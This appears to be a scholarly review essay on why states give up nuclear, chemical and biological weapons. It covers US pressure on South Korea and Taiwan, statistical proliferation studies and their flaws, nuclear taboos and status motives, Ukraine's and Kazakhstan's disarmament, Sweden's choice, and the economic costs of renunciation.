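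Pressure alone did not settle whether South Korea would stay away from weapons work, because President Carter then planned to withdraw American ground troops. *Atomic Assurance*, a study of alliances and proliferation, opens with a mid-1977 meeting in Seoul where the American ambassador, officials and scientists discussed how to keep the country from such work. A nuclear scientist suggested, as one answer, that the United States extend its nuclear protection. Carter later suspended most of the withdrawal.

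Taiwan began its program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It used a Canadian research reactor of the same type that had produced the plutonium for India's test. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory and promise not to reprocess fuel. Taiwan secretly resumed work on reprocessing in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official and CIA informant, left for the United States, and the Reagan administration soon forced Taiwan to shut the reactor.

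American pressure did not stop every program. During the 1970s the United States also tried to stop Brazil, Iran and Pakistan from importing enrichment or reprocessing technology. Miller finds that it succeeded at least partly in every case, either blocking the sale or getting stricter safeguards. Pakistan built a bomb anyway. Taiwan and South Korea had more to lose, because a bomb was still years away for them and without American protection they would have had to face China or North Korea in the meantime.

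In an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller used these two countries to explain why sanctions look less effective than they are. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions against weapons programs much more credible. Governments that depended on the United States could expect to be sanctioned if they started a program, and most did not start one. Those that went ahead were mainly isolated governments with little to lose, so the sanctions the United States imposed usually failed. Datasets record few of the cases in which the threat worked, because those governments gave in privately or avoided sanctions by never starting a program.

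In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Rupal Mehta argues that the United States does best with states that already have programs when it offers rewards and keeps the threat of military force in the background.

### Does coercion backfire?

Petrovics argues that coercion often makes matters worse. A threat makes it riskier to have a weapons program, but it also gives the target reason to think it has an enemy and may need a bomb. A lasting agreement suggests the opposite. To test this, Petrovics recorded ten policies that other countries used toward states with weapons programs, then checked whether each state expanded or cut its enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year.

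The table raises e to the power of each main coefficient, which gives the number by which a policy multiplies the odds of an outcome. "Clear" marks results that would come up less than 5 percent of the time if the policy made no difference.

| Policy toward the state | Odds of expanding its plants | Odds of cutting them |
|---|---|---|
| Military dispute | × 1.9 (clear) | × 2.8 (clear) |
| Explicit military threat | × 2.2 | × 1.3 |
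| Sanctions over its nuclear program | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |
| Reduced diplomatic ties | × 0.7 | × 1.3 |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | × 1.2 | × 1.8 (clear) |
| Limited defense agreement, such as a promise not to attack | × 1.4 | × 1.8 |
| Foreign aid | × 1.2 | × 1.0 |

These numbers support the argument less strongly than Petrovics suggests. Sanctions had no clear effect in either direction, although Petrovics describes them as counterproductive. Military threats look more counterproductive, because states expanded their plants after 23 percent of the years with threats and only 14 percent of the years without. But the data contain only 26 country-years with threats, so the 23 percent is based on six cases.

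Military disputes are the only form of coercion with a clear link to expansion, and they have an even stronger link to roll-back. But they are a poor measure of attempts to stop a nuclear program, because some dispute was under way in about three-quarters of the country-years, and many were over borders or other quarrels. The variable may mostly reflect which states are in dangerous regions, and those states could have other reasons to change their nuclear plans often.

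The finding on cooperation agreements is firmer, but it could still reflect reverse causation. Petrovics compares each policy with what the state did the next year, so that the policy comes before the response. But a leader who has already privately decided to wind down a weapons program will find it easier to sign an agreement, and foreign governments will be more willing to offer one. The data would then show an agreement followed by a roll-back even if the agreement had not influenced the decision.

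The measure of roll-back is also very broad. Petrovics chose it to catch small steps that other datasets miss, such as Iran's temporary freeze in 2003, and it does that well. But the five recognized nuclear powers account for 58 of the 103 roll-back years listed in the paper's appendix. The United States has 19, more than any other country. Closing an old American plant counts as much as closing one in Libya. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine have no roll-back years, even though they gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil, because the measure counts plants and not warheads. Taiwan has only one, although the United States made it stop twice. Countries with large nuclear industries probably have both more cooperation agreements and more old plants to close, which could produce part of the link between cooperation agreements and roll-back.

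These findings do not show that coercion works. Pauly's more favorable figures count concessions to individual demands, whereas Petrovics looks at the size of a state's plants. Petrovics also leaves open whether it matters who applies the pressure, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan suggest that it matters a great deal. A protector's threat to leave may make a state want the bomb, as an enemy's threat does. But the protector can withdraw something the state needs now, and by staying it can remove the state's reason for wanting the bomb.

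In the volume by Gibbons and colleagues, Doreen Horschig finds early signs that governments are using strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations against nuclear programs more often. Petrovics's data end in 2012, so they do not cover Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement or the Israeli and American bombing of its enrichment plants in June 2025.

### Few events and disputed dates

Treating each country-year as a separate observation makes the historical evidence look much larger than it is. Petrovics's appendix includes 48 years for South Africa, but South Africa decided to give up its bombs only once. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, object that such observations are not independent. A country's policy in one year depends heavily on its policy the year before and on what its neighbors are doing.

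There have been so few nuclear weapons programs that a disagreement about how to code one or two can change a study's result. Jo and Gartzke code Australia and Egypt as never having had a weapons program. Christopher Way's updated version of the Singh and Way data, which Miller uses, lists both as having pursued the bomb. Way codes Sweden as having only explored the option, so a study that uses his data to examine why states stop pursuing nuclear weapons will leave Sweden out.

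Disagreement over when programs began causes similar trouble. Petrovics dates Iran's active pursuit of a weapon from 1989, while Miller puts the start of the program during the war with Iraq, which ended in 1988. Participants in the South African program give starting dates from 1974 to 1978. Hazard models depend on timing, so moving a starting date by a few years changes which threats, sanctions and treaties appear to have come first. Bleek tried to reduce the confusion by explaining his choice of each date, listing plausible alternatives and noting where other scholars differ.

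Secrecy makes some of these errors impossible to correct. American intelligence found North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, and took two more years to realize that it was well suited to making plutonium. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no nuclear weapons program in Iraq, which then secretly acquired enrichment technology. Both programs eventually came to light, so historians could fill in the dates. But if a government started a small program and dropped it without anyone noticing, the data would show a state that never had one. The data would therefore omit a reversal, which is the kind of case that studies of renunciation need.

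Even when a state's nuclear activities are known, their purpose may be unclear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Latency and Hedging* (2019) warns that analysts' assumptions shape how they interpret a nuclear program's purpose, and that a state's motives can change during the many years a program takes.

Forecasters also rely on these judgments. PNNL, an American government laboratory, tested a model by "back-casting", which means using a past year's data to predict what each country was doing that year. It had to test many years because so few states are at any stage of proliferation at one time. PNNL checked the predictions against Singh and Way's categories, so a prediction that differed from their classification of Sweden would have counted as an error.

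### How few predictors hold up

In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had used to explain proliferation. Solingen and Malnight describe his three methods. With extreme bounds analysis, he ran each variable through many versions of a model to see whether its effect held when the other variables changed. With cross-validation, he fitted a model to some cases and used it to predict the others. With random forests, a machine-learning method, he had a computer repeatedly split the data to look for complicated patterns that an ordinary formula would miss.

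No variable has consistently explained or predicted nuclear proliferation in statistical studies. Some variables fit the cases used to build a model but predicted new cases poorly, and the published models did little better than a very simple one. Researchers have also proposed more explanations than there are cases to test them on, so some will fit by luck. Researchers continue to add new explanations; *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013), for example, found that leaders who had once been rebels were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

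Bell leaves open the possibility that threats, alliances and trade have an effect, because a real cause can look weak if it works indirectly or if researchers measure it badly. Solingen and Malnight agree, and give trade as an example of poor measurement. Studies often use a country's trade as a share of its economy to measure whether its leaders favor the world market. Park Chung-hee chose to open South Korea to the world economy in 1964, when its trade was still very low, so this measure would have wrongly classified him as a leader who did not favor the world market.

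The causes of proliferation may also change over time. Kaplow (2024) objects in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* that most studies treat them as fixed. In Petrovics's results, the odds that a state with a weapons program would expand its plants were, other things being equal, more than twice as high before 1990 as afterward. If a variable mattered in 1955 but not in 1995, a model that averages over both periods will understate its effect in the first and overstate it in the second.

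Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, note that most researchers had tried to explain past programs, not predict new ones, and they used statistical learning to build a model for prediction. That is a sensible response to Bell, but no method can increase the number of past cases. Some researchers assume a rate instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a simulation of how technology might help states hide a program, assumes a 5 percent yearly chance that a state will secretly try to build a bomb, or about 39 percent over ten years. A round number is reasonable because the simulation is meant to isolate the effect of technology, but the 5 percent figure is not an estimate from the historical record.

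The finding that states in danger and without a strong ally are more likely to seek nuclear weapons is still somewhat credible, because archival evidence also supports it. Estimates of the size of any single effect are much less reliable, especially for decisions to stop a program.

### The case that no dataset contains

No superpower has given up nuclear weapons. The United States has had them since 1945 and the Soviet Union, then Russia, since 1949, a total of 158 country-years up to 2026. In the 19 American roll-back years in Petrovics's data, the United States made cuts in its plants but kept its arsenal.

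The chance of an event can be above zero even if none has been recorded. If every year were an independent trial with the same odds, 158 years without an event would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a yearly chance of up to about 1.9 percent, or 17 percent over a decade. But the years are not independent, since they come from two countries that each kept their weapons largely because the other did. The record therefore contains far less information than 158 independent trials would.

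Findings about other states are hard to apply to superpowers. South Africa had only six bombs to dismantle, and most of the other reversals involved states that had not yet built a weapon. Taiwan and South Korea stopped because a stronger country could withdraw its protection, and no country can do that to a superpower.

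## Status, reputation and moral pressure as motives

Datasets can record whether a state joined a treaty or came under sanctions, but not whether its leaders wanted other countries to admire them, a motive historians repeatedly find. French leaders wanted a bomb partly as the mark of a great power, de Klerk wanted the world to accept South Africa again, and Nixon gave up toxins at least partly because keeping them would have looked bad. Writers often group these motives under "norms", although wanting a weapon for its prestige and wanting credit for giving it up have opposite effects on policy.

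### What each motive predicts

A government that wants a weapon for prestige has to let people know about it. It will test the weapon openly and resent rules that let only other countries have one. India's 1974 test fits this pattern. Sagan cites a poll from the following month in which nine in ten of the literate adults who had heard of the test said they were proud of it. Such a government should lose interest when the weapon stops impressing people, or when the government finds another way to impress them. Prestige is a poor explanation for South Africa's arsenal, because the government did not admit to having its six bombs and so could not gain much admiration from them.

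Giving up a weapon can also bring prestige. A government that wants prestige needs an audience, so it will care about the timing and wording of its announcement and expect something in return. If the reward disappoints, the government is likely to feel cheated, as Libyan officials did by 2005. It may also be tempted to take the credit while holding something back. South Africa enjoyed the benefits of joining the NPT for twenty months before it admitted that it had built a bomb.

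Leaders may instead see their country as one that does not have such weapons. Then nobody orders a study of what a bomb would cost or asks for anything in return for going without one, and the restraint continues even when it puts the country at a disadvantage. This motive is the hardest to document because the evidence for it is mostly an absence of papers, which is also what a researcher would find if the country had never needed a bomb.

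### How a treaty could change what states want

In *Nonproliferation Norms*, the political scientist Rublee uses social psychology to distinguish three reasons why a state might go without nuclear weapons. Under persuasion, its leaders come to believe that they are better off without the bomb. Under social conformity, they still want it, but care more about gaining the rewards of complying or avoiding the penalties of refusing. Under identification, they follow the example of a country that matters to them. Rublee applies the same theory to the NPT in an article, noting that only four states acquired nuclear weapons in roughly the first four decades of the treaty.

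Sagan describes how a treaty could have this effect by creating, through negotiations and review conferences, a group of diplomats and defense officials whose careers depend on it and who argue for it at home. A government that joined to get cheap reactor fuel may, twenty years later, employ a department of people who believe in nonproliferation.

Restraint based on conformity is likely to end when the rewards do, and restraint based on identification is likely to end when the admired country changes its policy or loses its standing. Restraint based on persuasion is likely to survive these changes. Libya, one of Rublee's five cases, looks like conformity throughout, since it joined the NPT to get a Soviet reactor and then cheated. Rublee warns that if governments let the treaty system decay, states that have held back may reconsider. The warning implies that much of today's restraint is not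 based on persuasion, since a state that no longer wanted the bomb would need less encouragement to go without it.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans examines individual leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. He thinks scholars should ask why any state builds the bomb, rather than why most do not. He argues that nobody can calculate the consequences of building a bomb in advance, so the decision reflects how the leader sees the nation.

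His chapter *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices* classifies leaders by two beliefs about the foreign country or countries they measure their own against. An "oppositional" leader sees the relationship as us against them, while a "sportsmanlike" one may compete hard but thinks both sides belong to a wider community. A "nationalist" believes his country is naturally equal or superior to the other, while a "subaltern" believes it is naturally inferior.

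| Leader's view of the nation | Emotion | Build the bomb? | Seek independent nuclear technology? | Resist the nonproliferation regime? | Seek a superpower's nuclear guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely | Likely | Ambiguous to likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
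| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Ambiguous to unlikely |

Fear makes a leader overestimate the threat, think less carefully and want to act quickly. It also makes the bomb attractive as a way to feel safer, whether or not it makes the country safer. Pride makes the leader more confident that the country can build a bomb by itself and avoid accidents. Hymans therefore expects an oppositional nationalist to choose the bomb in a hurry, without much study of the alternatives, provided the country has some nuclear experience and is dealing intensely with its rival, and the leader controls the state.

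The sportsmanlike nationalist is the most useful type of leader for studying renunciation. Such leaders build reactors and denounce the NPT as unfair, which foreign intelligence services may mistake for a weapons program. But they do not want a bomb, and may even argue that abstaining brings more status than building one.

Hymans's theory explains why leaders start programs better than why they stop. It assumes that a leader takes office with a stable view of the nation. Tage Erlander first favored a Swedish bomb and later turned against it, and Gaddafi pursued a bomb for three decades before trading the program away. If their idea of the nation stayed the same, something else changed their minds. South Africa fits the theory better, since its policy changed soon after de Klerk became president, though he had other reasons to act. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because a historian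 who knows that a leader built a bomb will easily find fear and pride in his speeches. Evidence of how he saw the nation therefore has to come from before the decision.

### Why a taboo on use is not a taboo on possession

The best-developed work on moral restraint concerns the use of weapons rather than their possession. Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* starts from cases in which a state held back although it had no retaliation in kind to fear. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves on the Pacific islands, where it would have worked well. It also did not use nuclear weapons in the decade after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when it had a near monopoly on them.

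Some scholars trace the stigma on chemical weapons to a series of historical accidents. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet made, and they agreed partly because the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened people into wanting a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on gas warfare against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. Delegates accepted it as a restatement of older rules. The treaty containing the ban never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

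The stigma was also tied to status, because respecting the ban was part of being considered a "civilized" country. Italy excused its use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to be considered civilized. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas by telling Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent".

The nuclear taboo does not require states to give up their weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, and notes that, unlike most taboos, it does not completely forbid acquiring the forbidden object or preparing to use it. Tannenwald's book *The Nuclear Taboo* counts only dropping or launching a weapon as use, and excludes deterrence and threats. A government can therefore believe that using nuclear weapons first would be deeply wrong and still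 want an arsenal to deter others from doing it.

The taboo on using nuclear weapons may help nuclear powers keep them. Price and Tannenwald argue that it made deterrence between the superpowers look stable and legitimate, and helped justify denying the bomb to almost everyone else. States banned the use of chemical weapons nearly seventy years before they banned possession.

Taboos on use also have limits. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against Japan and concludes that people become willing to break a taboo when it conflicts with another value they hold. After a large gas attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, pointed out that both sides denied responsibility, and thought the outcry had strengthened the norm. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under threat of American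 air strikes, so stigma alone does not explain its decision.

### What the surveys measured

Since 2013 researchers have tested whether the public holds the nuclear taboo by using survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups of people slightly different versions of an invented crisis and compare the answers. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin 2025) reviews this work. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda and found little sign that moral rules constrained them. Respondents preferred conventional weapons when everything else was equal, but many accepted nuclear weapons when those would work better.

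A later experiment described a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Varying the death toll let the researchers separate opposition to nuclear weapons themselves from opposition to killing civilians. Across this group of studies, which also covered Britain, France and Israel, support for a nuclear strike fell as expected civilian deaths rose.

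Other researchers changed the questions and got different results. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran one of the experiments with added questions about ethics and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain people significantly. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion over an empty area. Nobody would die in that scenario, so the objection must be to something besides civilian deaths.

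As nuclear weapons become more accurate and less powerful, a rule against killing civilians could offer much less protection than a rule against nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin cite estimates that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with current long-range missiles, while accurate low-yield weapons might cut the toll to as few as 700. They also object that the surveys treat norms as fixed, when politicians constantly argue over what a norm means and use one norm, such as self-defense, against another.

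These experiments provide little evidence about renunciation. They measured whether ordinary people would approve of using a weapon in a war described in a few paragraphs, not whether leaders would give up an arsenal in peacetime. Sagan can therefore argue without contradiction that norms helped disarm Ukraine but only weakly restrain the American public.

### Who sets the rules

Realists doubt that these norms have much force of their own. They argue that states ban weapons they don't need and that powerful states decide which weapons are shameful. The NPT is a good example, since it recognizes five nuclear powers and treats any other as an offender. In *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, Farago accepts that norms and domestic politics influence nuclear decisions but concludes from several cases that security considerations shape both. He warns Washington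 not to count on norms to keep a threatened ally from building a bomb.

Constructivists, who hold that shared beliefs shape what states want, argue that the nuclear taboo developed against the wishes of the strongest state. American leaders in the 1950s expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as other countries could get them. Tannenwald shows that the US government for decades opposed efforts to ban their use, while protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pressed for a ban. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed.

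This answer works for the norm against using nuclear weapons but much less well for the norm against acquiring them, which matters most for renunciation. The norm against acquisition also served the interests of powerful states. Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they wrote the NPT largely to do so, although smaller states had their own reasons to support it.

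Constructivists' second reply is that usefulness is partly a matter of belief. Price and Tannenwald argue that if officers thought gas useless, the taboo was one reason, because an army that expects never to use a weapon does not train with it or improve it. This is a fair point about gas in the Second World War, but taken too far, it leaves no evidence that could count against the taboo, since even "we don't need it" becomes a sign of moral influence. The American review of 1969 shows that practical doubts can be distinguished from moral influence. Officials doubted germ weapons because incubation periods, which do not depend on moral views, meant that victims would not fall ill for days.

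### Ukraine's inheritance

Ukraine is the best test of these arguments because nearly every motive was present and they did not all appear at once. It inherited 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range weapons (Budjeryn 2022, *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*). Moscow kept control of launching them. Ukraine had a factory that built long-range missiles but could not enrich uranium or make plutonium for new warheads. Budjeryn considers the inheritance a generous start for a country that wanted the bomb.

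Ukraine's parliament pledged in July 1990 that the country would be non-nuclear, while it was still a Soviet republic and before it inherited Soviet nuclear weapons. Ukraine also asked to join the NPT before the treaty's review conference that year, but Moscow blocked the attempt. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* quotes one explanation for the request, that Ukraine wanted to "remind the outer world of its existence". The diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko explained that a nuclear Ukraine "could not have full independence". Moscow controlled the weapons, so Ukraine could not keep them without also keeping Moscow's officers.

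When Ukraine pledged in 1990 to renounce nuclear weapons, the United States had not yet threatened it or offered it anything, so bargaining cannot explain the pledge. Secretary of State James Baker set out the American terms in December 1991, when he said that republics seeking full independence should join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Sagan's reading, that Ukraine used the norm to assert its independence, fits these dates well. On this reading, Ukraine wanted credit for renouncing the weapons. That does not show that Ukrainians thought the weapons wrong, although the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986 had turned many of them against nuclear technology.

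After independence, Ukrainian politicians began to bargain. They disputed Russia's claim to be the only heir to the Soviet arsenal and said Ukraine owned the weapons on its soil. Budjeryn argues that they claimed ownership to seek payment and equal footing with Russia as a successor to the Soviet Union, not to keep a nuclear deterrent. Some outsiders thought Ukraine should keep the weapons. In 1993 the American realist John Mearsheimer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that only a nuclear deterrent would protect Ukraine from Russia.

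In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to give Russia the warheads on its territory in exchange for fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States promised money for dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, and the last warheads had left for Russia by mid-1996. The three countries did not promise to defend Ukraine. If an aggressor used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it, they would take the matter to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

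Kazakhstan, which had made no promise like Ukraine's, inherited 104 large missiles with 1,040 warheads. In January 1992 President Nursultan Nazarbayev told the French foreign minister that his country would join the NPT as a nuclear state. His officials based their argument on the treaty's definition of a nuclear power as a state that tested a weapon before 1967, since the Soviet Union had been testing in Kazakhstan since 1949. A foreign ministry memorandum that April expressed the prestige motive unusually plainly, proposing "temporary" nuclear status that would keep Kazakhstan influential "alongside leading powers".

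Baker told Nazarbayev by telephone that the NPT had no such category. In May 1992 Kazakhstan signed a defense treaty with Russia and several other former Soviet republics. Days later Nazarbayev went to Washington, where he committed Kazakhstan to giving up the weapons within seven years. He also had a deal to sign there with the oil company Chevron. Kazakhstan's parliament voted to join the NPT in December 1993, eleven months before Ukraine's did.

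Comparing Ukraine with Kazakhstan weakens the stronger versions of the normative argument. If an early non-nuclear identity had driven these decisions, Ukraine should have disarmed more readily than Kazakhstan. Ukraine's worse relationship with Russia and the fact that it had more to bargain over explain its delay better than its non-nuclear pledge explains its eventual agreement. Ukrainian support for keeping the weapons also more than doubled in little over a year, which is too fast a change for a settled identity.

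The treaty did limit what the new states could ask for, a narrower claim that is close to what Sagan argued. Nazarbayev had to make his case in the treaty's terms, and it failed on those terms. Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT* (2015) studies this effect in Ukraine, and her later article concludes that scholars have underrated it in all three countries that gave up Soviet weapons.

The rule held because the United States enforced it, as a realist can point out, but the NPT gave Washington much of its reason to do so. Budjeryn reports that nobody in Washington seriously feared an attack from the new states. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Dick Cheney, then defense secretary, at first even welcomed the spread of the weapons outside Russia because it would weaken Moscow. The State Department prevailed, largely out of concern for the NPT, which was due for a decision on its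 extension in 1995.

### How people have judged Ukraine's choice

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the Budapest promises both times. Days before the second invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine now had neither the weapons nor security. Shymanska (2020) notes that some Ukrainian politicians favored rearming before then, and attributes Ukraine's original decision to disarm to both norms and domestic politics.

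The historian Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, wrote that the story of Ukraine trading its arsenal for broken promises had become a "facile narrative". Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, still began by asking her about it.

Whether Ukraine was wrong to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory depends on what it could have had instead. In 1992 the alternative was to take control of weapons that Russian officers guarded, then maintain them without a warhead industry or Western help, while its economy was collapsing and Russia had every reason to stop it. Ukraine might have succeeded in time, but people who call the decision a mistake usually compare the Ukraine of 2022 with one that already had a working deterrent. The weaker part of the bargain was what Ukraine received, because a government that mainly wanted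 recognition as a respectable new state was in a poor position to demand a real defense commitment.

Gibbons and colleagues describe one group of states that sees Russia's nuclear threats as proof of the need for disarmament, and another that has turned toward deterrence. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, briefly spoke in favor of a South Korean bomb, then accepted closer nuclear planning with the United States. Ukraine has not started a weapons program. It did abandon its promise to remain permanently neutral, which it had made in the same article of its 1990 declaration as its promise not to have nuclear weapons, and in 2019 it wrote the goal of joining NATO into its constitution.

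### Did identity come first in Sweden?

Sweden later became known as one of the world's most active campaigners for disarmament, but the timing suggests that this identity does not explain its decision not to build a bomb. Alva Myrdal, who shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize for her disarmament work, led Sweden's delegation to the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962, when the Swedish military still wanted a bomb. Sweden was therefore campaigning for disarmament while keeping its own nuclear option open.

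Sweden's campaigning had roots in the movement of the 1950s, so its identity as a campaigner was not invented later to justify a decision made on other grounds. But that identity became widely accepted only after the weapons option had lapsed, when no party had to give anything up to share it. It then probably helped prevent the option from being revived, since a politician who proposed a Swedish bomb in 1980 would have had to overcome the country's view of itself as well as its obligations under the NPT.

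In 2017, Sweden and 121 other states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. The United States objected that membership would harm military cooperation, so Sweden had to choose between its image as a supporter of disarmament and its defense ties. In 2019, five years before Sweden joined NATO, the Swedish government decided not to sign.

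## What renunciation cost in money and lost opportunity

Unlike signing the 2017 ban, giving up the bomb in the 1960s put none of Sweden's military cooperation at risk, and it saved money. A simple ledger helps to show what each state stood to gain or lose. A state has reason to keep a weapon as long as

M + S + C > R + P

M is the weapon's military value, and S is the status it brings. C is its commercial value, meaning the income the state would lose by giving up the weapon and related technology. R is the running cost. P stands for penalties such as sanctions, lost trade and damaged relations.

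Nobody can assign a monetary value to M or S, so the formula cannot predict a decision, but it does show which figures matter. Money already spent does not count, because giving up the weapon would not recover it. A penalty counts only if giving up the weapon would end it.

### The bills in four countries

| Country | Cost of the weapon | Penalties and losses | Main reason for the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
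| United States (biological) | $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems; research budget about $20 million | No sanctions | None |
| Sweden | 1,115–1,988 million kronor for 100 weapons, by a 1962 estimate | No sanctions, but a risk of losing cheap uranium and missile technology | Nonproliferation |
| South Africa | R10 million a year in the early 1980s, R20–25 million by 1989; R36 million for new facilities | $15–27 billion from financial sanctions | Apartheid |
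| Libya | $100–200 million to Khan, after $100–500 million to Pakistan in the 1970s | Oil output at half its 1970s peak | Terrorism; from 1998, weapons as well |

Nixon's decision halved a research budget of about $20 million. The saving was roughly 0.01 percent of the annual American defense budget, which was then around $80 billion. Few Americans could have objected to the program's cost, because they had no way of knowing it. *CBW Events*, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes a *New York Times* editorial of April 1969 complaining that the spending had been impossible to work out since 1964, because the Pentagon scattered the research money through its budget under uninformative descriptions.

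Sweden faced a more serious bill, which grew as the planning became more realistic. According to the encyclopedia article *Swedish nuclear weapons program*, the estimates rose sharply in 1959 and 1960, when planners added a uranium plant, a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant that the 1958 drafts had left out. Wennstrom, in *The Spectator*, lists the military's worries about cost among the reasons the program ended. The military worried mostly that the program would take money from other purchases, such as fighter aircraft.

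In South Africa, sanctions cost far more than the bomb. If the program had spent R25 million in every year of the 1980s, plus the R36 million for facilities, it would have cost $286 million, counting each rand as a dollar. That is just under 2 percent of the lower estimate for financial sanctions. The enrichment plant may have cost extra, but it would have needed to cost dozens of times that total to close the gap. According to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, the economy grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1975 and 1991, while the population grew by 3 percent. At those rates, output per person fell by about a fifth.

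Most of that loss should not be counted in P, because foreign governments and banks were punishing South Africa for apartheid. The penalties for its nuclear program were much smaller. In 1975 and 1976 the Ford administration stopped supplying fuel for the Safari-1 research reactor and refused to refund what South Africa had paid for it. Later the United States withheld fuel for the Koeberg power station. Signing the NPT might have restored the fuel supply, but not the foreign loans.

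Libya's losses were also much larger than its weapons spending. It earned almost $12 billion a year from oil between 2000 and 2003, when it produced about half as much as in the 1970s. If sanctions caused the whole drop in output, they cost Libya roughly another $12 billion a year. Six days of that lost income would have paid Khan for a complete centrifuge plant. The true loss from sanctions must be lower, because part of the drop came from Gaddafi's decisions in the 1970s to nationalize foreign oil fields and drive out companies that knew how to run them.

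The United States banned Libyan crude oil in 1982 and froze Libyan assets in 1986, over terrorism and other disputes. *They Will Laugh at Us* notes that the earliest sanctions had no explicit link to nuclear work. The sanctions became tied to the weapons programs only in 1998, when Washington and London separated their demands over weapons from those over Lockerbie. Governments can therefore raise the economic cost of keeping a weapons program without imposing new sanctions, by offering to lift old ones if the program ends. Nobody made South Africa a comparable offer while apartheid lasted.

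### Exporters against the bomb

Sanctions hurt some people in a country much more than others. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, uses this difference to explain why governments that depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid the bomb. Their supporters are exporters, large banks, finance officials and skilled professionals, who suffer when foreign lenders and customers stay away. Governments supported by protected industries, state employees and nationalist or religious movements lose less from isolation, and a nuclear program can help them at home as a symbol of independence.

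Reformers also have a domestic reason to dislike nuclear programs. They usually want to shrink the state, and the nuclear establishment is often one of its most bloated parts. Argentina and Brazil put billions of dollars into nuclear projects in the 1970s, then cut them back in the 1980s and 1990s as their governments reduced their role in the economy. Solingen also argues that bombs are expensive, citing a forecast that an Indian weapons program would take three-quarters of the outlay of a proposed five-year plan. Homi Bhabha gave a far lower estimate when he lobbied for an Indian bomb.

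South Korea is Solingen's best example. Its economy was growing by more than 10 percent a year on foreign loans, technology and markets, and President Park gave up his program when the United States threatened the two countries' economic relationship. In 1974 Egypt opened its economy to foreign capital and, together with Iran, proposed a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In Pakistan, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who took office in 1990 promising free markets, offered India a regional ban on nuclear weapons the next year. Moeen Qureshi, a former vice president of the World Bank who briefly led Pakistan in 1993, tried to freeze its nuclear work. Solingen later compared nine countries in *Nuclear Logics* and found that restraint was normal in East Asia, except in North Korea, but unusual in the Middle East, where Egypt was the exception.

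American protection could explain the same pattern in East Asia, since South Korea, Taiwan and Japan relied on the United States for defense as well as trade. Solingen answers that Egypt, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their programs without a superpower's guarantee, while North Korea and Pakistan continued theirs despite having powerful allies. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers, Solingen accepts that alliances mattered but argues that leaders chose them partly because protection let them concentrate on growth. That is plausible, but it makes the effect of trade very hard to separate from that of the alliance.

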